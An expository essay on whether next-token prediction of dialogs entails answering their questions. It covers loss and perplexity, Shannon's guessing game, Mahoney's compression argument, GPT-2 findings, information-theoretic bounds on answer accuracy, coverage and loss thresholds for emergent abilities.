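# Does predicting dialogs well require solving the problems the dialogs contain?

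## What does it mean to predict a dialog well?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models. They answer questions, translate sentences and work through mathematics, although the first stage of their training consists only of predicting an enormous body of text. According to an old argument, this is unsurprising, because predicting a correct reply to a question in a dialog requires whatever answering the question requires. Part of that argument can be proved, and part is a claim about how trained programs happen to turn out. The two parts are hard to separate until "predicting well" has a definite meaning.

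### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token. Words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. Next-token prediction means assigning every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far, so that the probabilities add up to one.

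Take three short dialogs, each a question and a reply. The tokens in bold are the answer tokens, the ones that state the answer.

| Question | Reply |
|---|---|
| What is 47 + 38? | It is **85**. |
| How do you say "the cat sleeps" in French? | You say **Le chat dort**. |
| What is the capital of Australia? | It is **Canberra**. |

Predicting these dialogs also means predicting all the text outside the answers, including the questions. Most of that text has little to do with arithmetic, French or geography. Nobody could know in advance that the asker would pick Australia over Austria, or that the reply would open with "It is" rather than "That would be". In a longer conversation, the answer tokens may be a very small part of the text.

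A model that assigns probabilities one token at a time also assigns a probability to a whole text. The rule is multiplication:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

where the bar reads "given". Suppose that after the question about Australia a model gives 0.5 to "It", then 0.98 to "is" once "It" is there, then 0.9 to "Canberra". Leaving the full stop aside, the probability of the reply is 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.441.

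Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that any distribution over whole documents also corresponds to one set of next-token probabilities. So with unlimited computing time, predicting next tokens well and predicting whole documents well are the same task. The tasks can differ when computing time is limited, as in Cao and Vempala's example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Whoever wrote it may have picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that works from left to right has the product first and must factor it to predict the next token well.

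### Loss, perplexity and excess loss

The usual score for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss. The loss on a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A lower loss means a better prediction. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the next word after "It is" is "Canberra", counted as one token. A model that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats. A model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats, about 44 times as much. The second model's loss is the same whether it puts the remaining 0.99 on Sydney or spreads it across the vocabulary. The loss would be zero at a probability of 1 and infinite at a probability of 0, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

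Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities for a whole reply into a sum. The first model's losses are 0.693 on "It", 0.020 on "is" and 0.105 on "Canberra", for a total of about 0.82, or 0.27 per token. If the second model assigns the same probabilities to "It" and "is", its average loss is 1.77 per token. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower this average. Jurafsky and Martin explain that at each position the model receives the true preceding tokens, regardless of what it predicted for them.

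Researchers often report perplexity in place of loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the model did as badly as if it had chosen evenly among 100 tokens. On the Canberra token alone, the two models have perplexities of 1.11 and 100. Jurafsky and Martin give measured perplexities for some very simple models tested on 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. A model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962. One that used the previous word had a perplexity of 170, and one that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109. Loss and perplexity are both averages per token, so a comparison is only fair between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

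No model can reach a loss of zero on real dialogs, because people answer the same question differently. Suppose half of those who answer the question about Australia begin with "It" and the other half begin with "Canberra". The best prediction for the first token of the reply then gives each a probability of 0.5, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693 nats in either case. A model that gave 0.8 to "It" and 0.2 to "Canberra" would have an average loss of 0.916. The minimum of 0.693 is the entropy of that token, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is. The remaining 0.223 is the excess loss, the only part that a better model could remove.

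Cao and Vempala prove the general form of this split, which holds for the total loss over a text:

expected loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's

The mathematical name for the excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper, uses the same equation and labels the entropy "irreducible loss".

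Nobody knows the entropy of human dialog, so we can't calculate a model's excess loss from its loss. We can still compare two models that predict the same text. The entropy is the same for both, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses.

The text also has to be new to the model. If the dialog was in the training data, the model may give "Canberra" a high probability because it memorized the string. Jurafsky and Martin warn that such contamination inflates a model's scores, and add that the test text should resemble the text people want to use the model for. A model may predict hotel bookings well but chemistry lessons poorly. A model therefore predicts dialogs well if it has a low excess loss on dialogs of a stated kind that were not in its training data.

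### How a predictor comes to answer

A predictor returns only a list of probabilities. To get an answer, someone supplies the question as text and lets the program continue it. Jurafsky and Martin use a prompt (the text a user supplies) that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", as in a printed list of questions and answers. "Charles" should get a high probability there, because the training data contain many such lists. The program appends "Charles" to the text and runs the model again, and now "Darwin" is the likely token. A question can also be posed as an unfinished sentence. In an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, an OpenAI model completes a sentence about the actress who played Rose in the film *Titanic* by giving her name.

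Someone has to choose how the program picks a token from the list. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so a model that gives "Canberra" 0.9 produces it nine times in ten at that point, and a model that gives it 0.01 produces it once in a hundred. Most-probable decoding, also called greedy decoding, always takes the top token, so the model that gives "Canberra" 0.9 produces it every time. Greedy decoding also makes longer texts repetitive, and taking the top token at every step does not always produce the most probable reply as a whole.

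A setting called temperature allows sampling that falls between always choosing the most likely token and drawing tokens according to the model's original probabilities. The network ends by producing a raw score for each token, and the program divides these scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Temperatures below one shift probability toward the highest-scoring tokens. In a toy example with four words, Jurafsky and Martin show the top word's probability rising from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. This matters for judging answers because a wrong answer may be one unlucky draw from a model that gave the right answer a much higher probability.

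### Base models, assistants and thinking

A model that has been through only the prediction stage is called a base model, and it treats an instruction as more text to continue. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models that resembles the French dialog above. Given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", the model produced "The small dog crossed the road." This is useless as a translation but not obviously a bad prediction, since English text that mentions "the small dog" often goes on to say more about the dog. Base models aren't trained to take turns, so *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the character that chat assistants present, probes them with unfinished sentences such as "My job is to".

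*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a developer can use a base model as a rough assistant by carefully choosing the text it continues. The developer writes what looks like a transcript of a user talking to an assistant, puts the question in the user's part, and has the model continue the assistant's part. One early version opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful. The model is still only predicting text, but the transcript makes a helpful reply the likely continuation.

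Post-training changes the model itself. It usually begins with more next-token prediction, on instructions paired with good responses. This step scores the model only on the responses, so, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out, it gives no direct signal about what users tend to write. Developers then raise the probability of responses that people (or other models) preferred over alternatives, and they reward correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics. The later rewards don't measure how well the model predicts what a person would have replied. A base model's probability of 0.9 for "Canberra" is an estimate of how often that token comes next in text like this, whereas an assistant's 0.9 also reflects what its developers wanted it to produce.

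Many assistants now think before they answer, which here means that they write ordinary tokens for themselves. For 47 + 38, a model might first write that 7 and 8 make 15, that the 5 stays and the 1 carries, and that 4, 3 and 1 make 8. With those tokens in the context, "85" can be far more probable than it was straight after the question. Recorded dialogs between people seldom contain such working. When a model's loss is measured on them in the standard way, it has to predict "85" directly after "It is", without first writing down the carry. The same model may therefore seem poor at predicting the sum in a recorded dialog even if it answers well when it can think first.

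### Prediction, correct answers and solved problems

The old argument treats two claims as one, though one can be true without the other. The first is that a low loss on dialogs guarantees correct answers. This needs proof, because loss is an average over every token of every dialog, while a correct answer depends on a few tokens in one dialog. Jurafsky and Martin write that lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on tasks such as translation but does not guarantee it, and they advise checking performance on the task itself.

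The other claim is that a correct answer shows that the model solved the problem. A model can produce "85" by carrying the one, a procedure that works for any sum, or by recalling a stored copy of "47 + 38 = 85". Both methods may give the token the same probability in this dialog, in which case any loss computed on it is the same for both. Marks and colleagues hold that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires an understanding of long multiplication, which is surely right for products that nobody has ever written down, but less clearly right for those that are common in schoolbooks. No procedure yields Canberra as the capital of Australia. A model either has that fact or lacks it, and we can test at most whether it gives the fact however the question is worded, and whether the fact fits with the rest of what the model has about Australia. "Le chat dort" could be a stored phrase too,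 but there are far too many French sentences for a model to store them all.

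## Why would predicting a dialog require answering its questions?

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, wanted to measure how predictable English is. Tables of letter frequencies gave a rough estimate, but they covered only two or three letters at a time, so they left out grammar, meaning and most of what a reader knows. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) had a person predict the text instead, because anyone who speaks a language implicitly has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language".

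The reader guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counted as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, the reader was told the correct letter and moved on to the next. In a passage that began "The room was not very light", the reader guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69 percent. Most errors came at the start of a word or syllable, where the text could continue in many ways. In a second version, the reader kept guessing each letter until it was right. The first guess was right for 79 of 102 letters, and only eight letters took more than five guesses. In the word "motorcycle", the "m" took seven guesses, the first "c" took four, and each of the other letters took one.

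When the reader could see the preceding 100 letters, their first guess at the next character was right 80 times in 100. Without any preceding text, the best guess is a space, which is right about 18 times in 100. Shannon used such counts to estimate the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter (a bit is about 0.69 nats), compared with 4.76 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely.

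The game also connects prediction with compression. If we replace every letter the reader guessed correctly with a dash, most of the letters disappear, but an identical twin of the reader could restore them by making the same guesses. So anyone with a good predictor can also store text in less space.

### Roses are ___

In general, the best code for a text *s* takes log₂ 1/P(s) bits, where P(s) is the probability of the text. This length is the text's total cross-entropy loss in bits. A model with a lower loss produces a smaller file, so a text compression competition tests how well models predict text.

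Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, proposed using such a competition to test for artificial intelligence. The usual proposal was the Turing test, in which a judge asks written questions and tries to tell a machine from a person. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) observed that answering "What are roses?" for a judge "seems to require the same type of real-world knowledge" as predicting the next word in "Roses are ___".

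The note doesn't prove this, but it reports a relevant experiment. Mahoney ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd*, then scrambled the text by swapping letters within words, whole words or whole phrases. The swaps were reversible, so the scrambled text held the same information. The programs that compressed the original novels best also made the most use of the order of words and phrases, so better prediction went with using more of the structure of English. But the best program still needed 1.86 bits per letter for *Alice*, and nobody could have used that program to find out what roses are.

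### From probabilities to answers

The argument took its mathematical form in an online discussion. Bowery (2005), in *The C-Prize*, proposed a prize for compressing a large body of text, arguing that anyone who can predict what a person will say has modeled that person's mental processes. Mahoney replied in the same thread with a short proof, and admitted to "glossing over some assumptions". *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, last updated 2009) gives a fuller version in support of a similar, later competition.

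Suppose a machine can compute P(s) for every string *s*, including whole dialogs. Let *q* be a question, or a dialog that ends in one, let *a* be a possible answer, and let *qa* be the two joined together. Then

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

For each possible answer, the machine computes the probability of the question followed by that answer and divides it by the probability of the question alone. This gives the probability of each answer given the question, and the machine draws an answer at random according to these probabilities. If P is the distribution that a person's dialogs follow, the machine gives every answer exactly as often as that person would, and a judge who sees only the answers can't tell the two apart.

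Suppose that 1,000 of every billion dialogs open with "What is the capital of Australia?" These numbers are invented.

| Reply | Dialogs per billion with this question and reply | P(a \| q) |
|---|---|---|
| "It is Canberra." | 450 | 0.45 |
| "Canberra." | 400 | 0.40 |
| "It is Sydney." | 50 | 0.05 |
| "Sydney." | 30 | 0.03 |
| Any other reply | 70 | 0.07 |

P(q) is 1,000 in a billion, and the first reply gets 450/1,000 = 0.45. The machine names Canberra 85 times in 100 and Sydney eight times in 100, because the people in these dialogs do. The question's rarity cancels out, because if people asked it ten times as often, every count would be ten times as large and the last column would stay the same. So it doesn't matter that nobody can predict which country the asker will pick. A language model doesn't have to divide, since multiplying its next-token probabilities over the reply gives P(a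 | q) directly.

Mahoney assumed that the judge and the human contestant share the same distribution P, so that both would answer any question in the same way. He also assumed that the judge uses P to evaluate answers, and so notices when an answer differs from the one a person would give. Relaxing either assumption makes the test easier for the machine. If people differ from one another, the judge will expect some variation and may attribute the machine's odd answers to it. If the judge can't recognize an unlikely answer, such an answer won't count against the machine.

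That is a reasonable account of the Turing test, but relaxing the assumptions makes it easier for a machine to resemble a person without making its answers correct. For example, a judge who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will pass a machine that says so.

The 1999 note also shows that a machine can win without matching the human distribution, because it wins if its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than the person's do. Suppose it always replies "It is Canberra." A judge who knows the probabilities in the table has a loss of −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80 nats each time. The person's varied replies give the judge an average loss of about 1.17 nats, if "any other reply" counts as a single reply. The machine wins, but it would be a terrible predictor of people's replies, because its loss would be infinite as soon as somebody said just "Canberra." Mahoney concluded that optimal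 compression is harder than passing the test, since perfect prediction yields humanlike answers but isn't needed for them.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) calculates how long an imperfect predictor would go undetected in a simplified Turing test, where the judge asks nothing and reads a single stream of text from either a person or a machine. An ideal judge, who knows both distributions, stops when the odds reach 10 to 1. Each token moves the logarithm of the odds by the excess loss per token, on average, so the judge needs about (ln 10)/(excess loss) tokens. At 0.14 nats per token, Liu's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, the judge needs about 16 tokens. Halving the excess loss doubles that number. But the judge's evidence can come from punctuation and phrasing as easily as from factual answers, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of how good the answers are.

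### The same argument in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers came to the idea through practical work. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network only to predict the next sentence of a conversation, using computer helpdesk chats and a large set of movie subtitles. It solved a technical problem in a helpdesk chat and learned some facts from the subtitles, though it was often inconsistent. Vinyals and Le thought it did well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". Mahoney's argument implies that the objective was fine and that the network fell short because it was still far from perfect at prediction.

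In *The Natural Language Decathlon* (2018), McCann, Keskar and colleagues turned ten language tasks into question answering. Every training example has a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?", the context is the English sentence and the answer is the German one. The training loss is the sum of −log p over the answer tokens alone, so predicting the question does not lower it.

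The next year Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, pointed out that a language model could in principle learn the same tasks without anyone marking which tokens are the answers. Write the question and answer as one sequence, and the loss splits into two parts:

loss on the sequence = loss on the question tokens + loss on the answer tokens

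Ordinary language modeling minimizes the whole sum, while McCann and colleagues minimized only the last term. The two objectives share a minimum because the loss for any context is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, a textbook result restated in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020). A model that gives the true probabilities for every token also gives them for the answer tokens, so training on answers alone could not improve its predictions of the answers.

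Dialogs fit this scheme well. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes cutting each conversation at every turn, so that everything before the cut is the input and the next turn is the output. Training a model to predict that turn is then supervised training on context-response pairs.

A shared minimum helps a model only if the model reaches it, as Radford and colleagues acknowledged. Their preliminary experiments showed that large models could learn several tasks in this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision. A model with limited capacity may also have to do worse on some tokens to do better on others. The results of McCann and colleagues show a similar tradeoff between tasks, even though only answer tokens counted in all ten of their tasks. When they trained one design on all the tasks jointly instead of on each separately, its score for extracting stated relations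 from text rose from 15.6 to 28.0, but its translation score fell from 25.5 to 16.1.

Ordinary web pages aren't neat sequences of questions and answers, but Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would still learn the tasks people happen to demonstrate in such text, "in order to better predict them". They trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web pages and gave it a set of factual questions, with a few sample questions and answers at the top of the prompt. It answered 4.1 percent correctly, while the smallest model they trained got no more than 1 percent right. Radford himself got 14 out of 100. On the one percent of questions where GPT-2 was most confident, it was right 63.1 percent of the time. It could also translate a little, but badly. These scores are low, but they rose with the size of the model, as the argument implies they should for models still far from the minimum.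 According to the paper, even the largest model had not fully fitted its training text.

### Many tasks, or one reality

Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the idea concrete by looking at individual sentences. Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, describes next-word prediction as learning an enormous number of tasks at once, and gives pairs of possible next words:

| Task | Text so far | Likely next word | Unlikely next word |
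|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | The capital of Denmark is | Copenhagen | London |
| Arithmetic | A first-grade exam: 3 + 8 + 4 = | 15 | 11 |
| Translation | The Spanish word for "pretty" is | bonita | hola |

These examples make the argument look a little easier than it is. A model can rank Copenhagen above London just by associating Copenhagen with Denmark. Ranking it above Aarhus, Denmark's second city, would be better evidence that the model has learned which city is the capital. Wei concedes that the list is idealized and adds stranger cases from real text. For example, a model has to predict the comma after "initially proposed in 2017" and, soon afterwards, the word "relies", which may be impossible to predict.

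If the overall loss is a weighted average over all these tasks, as Wei suggests, it can fall without every task improving. Grammar may already be perfect while arithmetic is just starting to get better. In slides from 2024, Wei, in *Intuitions on language models*, sorts 202 test tasks by how accuracy changed with the scale of the model. It rose smoothly on 29 percent of them, jumped suddenly on 33 percent and stayed flat on 22 percent. (On most of the rest it had no relation to scale, and on a few it fell.)

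Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a stronger claim in 2023. In a conversation transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that compresses text very well learns some representation of the process that produced it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For text written by people, that reality includes their thoughts and feelings. Mahoney's machine only has to reproduce a person's answers, but Sutskever's would also have to understand why the person gives them. His claim therefore depends heavily on what counts as predicting "well", and he named no threshold.

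Sutskever was less confident about the models that existed two years later. In a second interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. He also found it very hard to tell how a model relies on its training text, since a mistake may only mean that the text happened to contain little on that topic.

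These remarks are consistent with the earlier ones. In 2023 he was describing what sufficiently good prediction would involve, and in 2025 he was describing the models that training had produced. Some of his 2025 complaint was also about later training by rewards, which he suspected developers aimed too closely at benchmarks. Still, a low loss doesn't show whether a model predicts well because it has grasped what lies behind the text or because it has seen so much text that little in a new dialog is unfamiliar.

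### The argument as numbered premises

Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Dialogs contain questions followed by answers.
2. The loss on each token is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the source.
3. So a near-perfect predictor, given a question from the source, produces the answers that people gave, about as often as they gave them.
4. For most questions, the answer that people gave most often is correct.
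5. So the near-perfect predictor's most probable answer is usually correct.
6. Nothing cheaper than the relevant knowledge, or the relevant work, could produce those probabilities.
7. So the near-perfect predictor has the knowledge or does the work.
8. Training on enough text yields predictors good enough for all of this to apply to them.

Probability theory alone gets us as far as a predictor that reproduces the answers in its source. The proof splits the excess loss in the same way as the loss:

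excess loss on dialogs = excess loss on questions + average excess loss on replies, given the question

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if the total is zero, both are zero. The model's probabilities for the replies then match the source's for every question that has any chance of occurring. This holds however the machine works inside. It doesn't cover a question that could never occur in the source, because P(q) is then zero and Mahoney's formula divides by zero. For example, if the source contains only dialogs about hotel bookings, a perfect predictor of it could give any answer to a question about organic chemistry.

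The most common answer may be right or wrong, depending on who wrote the dialogs. We would also need to measure whether training gets a model close enough to perfect prediction.

The claim that no simpler method would work is about what happens inside the machine, which the equations above don't describe. A large enough lookup table of dialogs and their frequencies would satisfy all of them without ever adding two numbers. Ruling out the table requires limiting the size of the machine or widening the range of questions. Mahoney's compression benchmark limits the size by counting the decompression program, so hiding a copy of the text inside it gains nothing. He also kept the text to one gigabyte, because with far more text a program could count how often a sentence occurs instead of applying grammar and meaning as a person would. GPT-2's training text was already 40 times that size.

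The claim is stronger for facts than for sums. A machine that reliably predicts "Canberra" rather than "Sydney" as Australia's capital must have that fact stored in some form, but it could predict "85" as the answer to a sum without doing any arithmetic.

### Where it could fail

The proof is about perfect predictors. A real model's loss is an average over tokens, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at answering the question. Suppose a change to a model halves the probability it gives to "Canberra", the only token that answers the question. This adds 0.69 nats to the loss on that token. If the change also lowers the loss by 0.02 nats on each of 40 other tokens in the dialog, the total loss falls by 0.11 nats.

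Better prediction doesn't remove errors in the source itself. In the invented dialogs about Australia, a perfect predictor has to give the wrong answer, Sydney, a probability of 0.08. If most people in the source had thought Sydney was the capital, a perfect predictor would give Sydney most of the probability. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, similarly objects that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen.

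People write down some knowledge that they seldom discuss in dialogs. Radford and colleagues trained on web pages because they worried that dialogs alone were too restrictive. But an encyclopedia article on Canberra and a reply to a question about Canberra are different contexts, and the shared minimum doesn't show whether getting better at predicting the article makes a model better at predicting the reply. Mahoney considered it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from raw text alone, but he thought that any knowledge that can be tested in words can also be learned in words, as when a blind person learns from others that the sky is blue.

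Finally, a model may learn a shortcut that works on most of the text it has to predict. According to work cited in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), a model that always receives the true preceding tokens in training can exploit correlations between nearby tokens and skip the reasoning the task was supposed to require. The shortcut then fails on new cases. GPT-2's errors look like the result of such shortcuts. Asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, it answered "Janet Yellen", who had held that post, with a probability of 51.5 percent. When Radford and colleagues tested it on questions about a document, it often answered a "who" question with some name from the document. That habit will lower the loss on many dialogs, because the answer to a "who" question is usually a name.

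## How good must prediction be before the answers come out right?

A perfect predictor of dialogs answers questions as the people in those dialogs do. No trained model is perfect, and a model's average loss is a poor guide to whether it is close enough to do the same, because answers make up such a small part of the text.

### What one answer is worth

Suppose the same two models, which give "Canberra" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, are tested on a 40-token dialog where it is the only answer token. If they make identical predictions for the other 39 tokens, the better model's loss is about 4.5 nats lower on the answer, or 0.11 nats per token over the whole dialog. That difference is easy to measure on a test text that contains only such dialogs. But if they are a thousandth of the text, and the rest is news, recipes and court records, predicting the answers better lowers the average loss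 by about 0.0001 nats per token, which is no more than slightly better predictions of commas could achieve.

The same arithmetic limits how wrong the answers can be when the loss is low. Let f be the share of tokens that are answer tokens, and let e be the model's average excess loss per token (not the base of natural logarithms). Then

e = f × (average excess loss on answer tokens) + (1 − f) × (average excess loss on other tokens)

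The last term can't be negative, so

average excess loss on answer tokens ≤ e/f

The two sides are equal only if every bit of the model's excess loss falls on answers. (The derivation assumes that the text before a token settles whether it is an answer token. If we chose tokens after seeing them, we could choose the ones that the model happened to overrate.)

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a limit on probabilities. Where the excess loss is k, the model's probability for any given next token is within √(k/2) of the true one. Averaged over the answer tokens, this becomes

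average error in probability ≤ √(e/(2f))

| Text | f | e | e/f | Limit on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 40-token dialogs with one answer token | 1/40 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| The same dialogs, as a thousandth of a larger corpus | 1/40,000 | 0.001 | 40 | 4.5 |
| Only the dialogs, with a weaker model | 1/40 | 0.14 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

In the first case, if the source gives correct answers a probability of 0.9 on average, the model is guaranteed to give them at least 0.76 on average. The other two cases guarantee nothing, because their bounds on the error are at least 1 and no probability can be wrong by more than that. The excess loss in the last row is Liu's estimate for GPT-4.

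Suppose that everyone in the source answers a given question correctly and in the same way. The excess loss on the answer token is then minus the logarithm of the model's probability for it. Greedy decoding is sure to choose that token if its probability is above one half, which means an excess loss below 0.69 nats. If the excess loss on answer tokens averages 0.04 nats, as in the first row, greedy decoding can get at most 0.04/0.69 of the answers, or 6 percent, wrong. Guaranteeing 90 percent correct answers in this way would require an excess loss below 0.0017 nats per token on text that contains only such dialogs, and below a thousandth of that in the larger corpus. GPT-4's estimated 0.14 is about 80 times the first figure and 80,000 times the second.

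GPT-4 could still name the capital of Australia. This guarantee therefore doesn't explain models' correct answers, since it allows for the unlikely case that all their errors occur in the answers.

Even a very low loss doesn't guarantee correct answers to rare questions. The limit applies to a single question if f is that question's share of the text. If one 40-token dialog in a million asks about Australia, a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9 raises its average loss by about a ten-millionth of a nat per token, which is too little to notice in a training run. The limit also compares the model only with its source, including the source's mistakes.

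### When the errors are spread out

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* contains a theorem of the same form for classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The paper treats classification as sentence completion. After a review, the true probability of ":)" is higher if the review was positive, and that of ":(" is higher if it was negative, so a weighted sum of next-word probabilities can do the sorting. For a model with an average excess loss of ε,

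classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Classification loss penalizes wrong and hesitant decisions. τ is the loss that would remain even with the true next-word probabilities, so it is small only if the words that follow a review reveal its verdict. B is the largest weight the sum puts on any word. It has to be large when the revealing words are improbable, because the sum must then magnify small differences. γ measures how much of the training text looks like the task, and it plays the role of f. If reviews are a thousandth of the corpus, the model could have an excess loss of 1,000ε on reviews and none anywhere else.

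The theorem helps explain why the wording of a prompt matters. Few people type ":)" after a review, but almost any writer will follow "This movie is" with a word like "good" or "boring", so B can be smaller. In one test, a classifier that used only a small GPT-2 model's probabilities for about 30 chosen words classified 82.6 percent of film-review sentences correctly, and 85.4 percent with a prompt added. The classifier still had to learn its weights from labeled reviews, which is easier than producing the answer unaided.

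The paper also shows that if a model's errors are scattered at random, regardless of context, instead of concentrated on the task, a refined version of γ is close to 1, and the penalty for the task being a small part of the corpus almost disappears. An overall excess loss of 0.001 would then mean an excess loss of about 0.001 on the answers. Real models lie somewhere between this case and the worst case, and we can't determine where from the theorem.

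### Coverage

Many uses of a model don't depend on its first answer. If a program can check answers, as with many mathematics problems, a user can draw N responses and keep the best, a method known as best-of-N. It works as long as a good response has a reasonable chance of turning up. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this precise with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

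Cov_N = the probability that P(response | prompt) / Q(response | prompt) is at least N

P is the distribution of the data, Q is the model's distribution, and the prompt and response come from the data. With N = 100, Cov_N is the share of responses in the data to which the model gives at most a hundredth of their true probability. A low Cov_N means good coverage. The paper proves that, if the data contain good responses, the failure rate of best-of-N is roughly proportional to Cov_N.

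The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, while Cov_N measures how often that logarithm reaches ln N. An average can't stay small if very large values are common, so a low KL divergence forces good coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

(The paper writes the denominator as log(N/e), where e is 2.718.) The KL divergence is summed over all the tokens in a response. At an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response has a KL divergence of 1 nat, so with N = 1,000, Cov_N is at most 0.17. A 1,000-token response has a KL divergence of 10 nats, which raises the limit to 1.7. That limit is uninformative because Cov_N can't exceed 1. At a fixed loss per token, the number of draws needed to guarantee a given success rate grows exponentially with the length of the response.

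Training usually gives better coverage than this. Chen and colleagues explain why with the example of a response too rare to appear in the training data. If its true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the model assigns it zero, the KL divergence is infinite, but Cov_N is only 1 in 10,000. They prove that, for at least some simple kinds of model, next-token prediction can reach good coverage with an amount of data that hardly depends on response length. When they trained small networks on tasks of three lengths, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, but the final coverage stayed the same.

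In another of their experiments, the two measures move in opposite directions. The prompt lists the connections in a network of numbered points, and the model has to write out a path from a start to a target. Between the two are eight layers of four points each, and most of these points are dead ends. Two of the layers have two usable points, one even and one odd, so there are four valid paths. In 90 percent of the training examples, the correct path goes through the point in each of these two layers whose parity matches the layer's number. In the other 10 percent, it goes through the other usable point in each. The prompt contains enough information to determine which rule applies, but the calculation is too hard for the model to learn.

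Chen and colleagues took a model trained equally on both rules and trained it further on this lopsided mixture. The KL divergence fell throughout. Coverage improved until about the middle of training, when the model handled both kinds of example equally well, and then got worse as fitting the common kind made the model worse at the rare one.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, one model gives each rule a probability of 0.5, and another gives the common rule 0.9 and the rare one 0.1.

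| | Even split | 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per path | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Correct with one draw | 50% | 82% |
| No correct path in five draws | 3.1% | 5.9% |

The model with the lower loss is better for someone who takes the first answer but worse for someone who can check five answers. So whether a lower loss is an improvement depends partly on how people will use the model.

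### Loss thresholds

None of these results says how low the loss of an actual model must be before it passes an actual test. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch to find out. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. All had the same design, the same way of splitting text into tokens and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Du and colleagues tested the three main models about every 43 billion tokens during training on twelve sets of questions. Four of the English sets show the pattern:

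| Test | What it asks | As the loss falls | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | Improves from the start | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | Which event is likely to come next | Improves from the start | −0.994 |
| MMLU | Exam questions with four choices | At chance until about 2.2 | −0.903 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | At chance until about 2.2 | −0.874 |

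Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. But on MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese tests of the same kinds, the loss could fall a long way with no effect on the score. None of the 28 smaller models, which were each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, did much better than chance on these four tests.

A sudden rise can be an artifact of scoring. If a test counts an answer only when the right choice has the highest probability, the model may improve steadily for a long time before its score changes. Du and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the model gave to the right choice on the two sets of exam questions. It stayed flat until the same point. A third measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices, and it improved earlier. But the Brier score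 can improve without the model learning any answers. With four choices, a model that puts all its probability on one at random has an average score of 1.5, and one that always gives each choice a quarter has 0.75.

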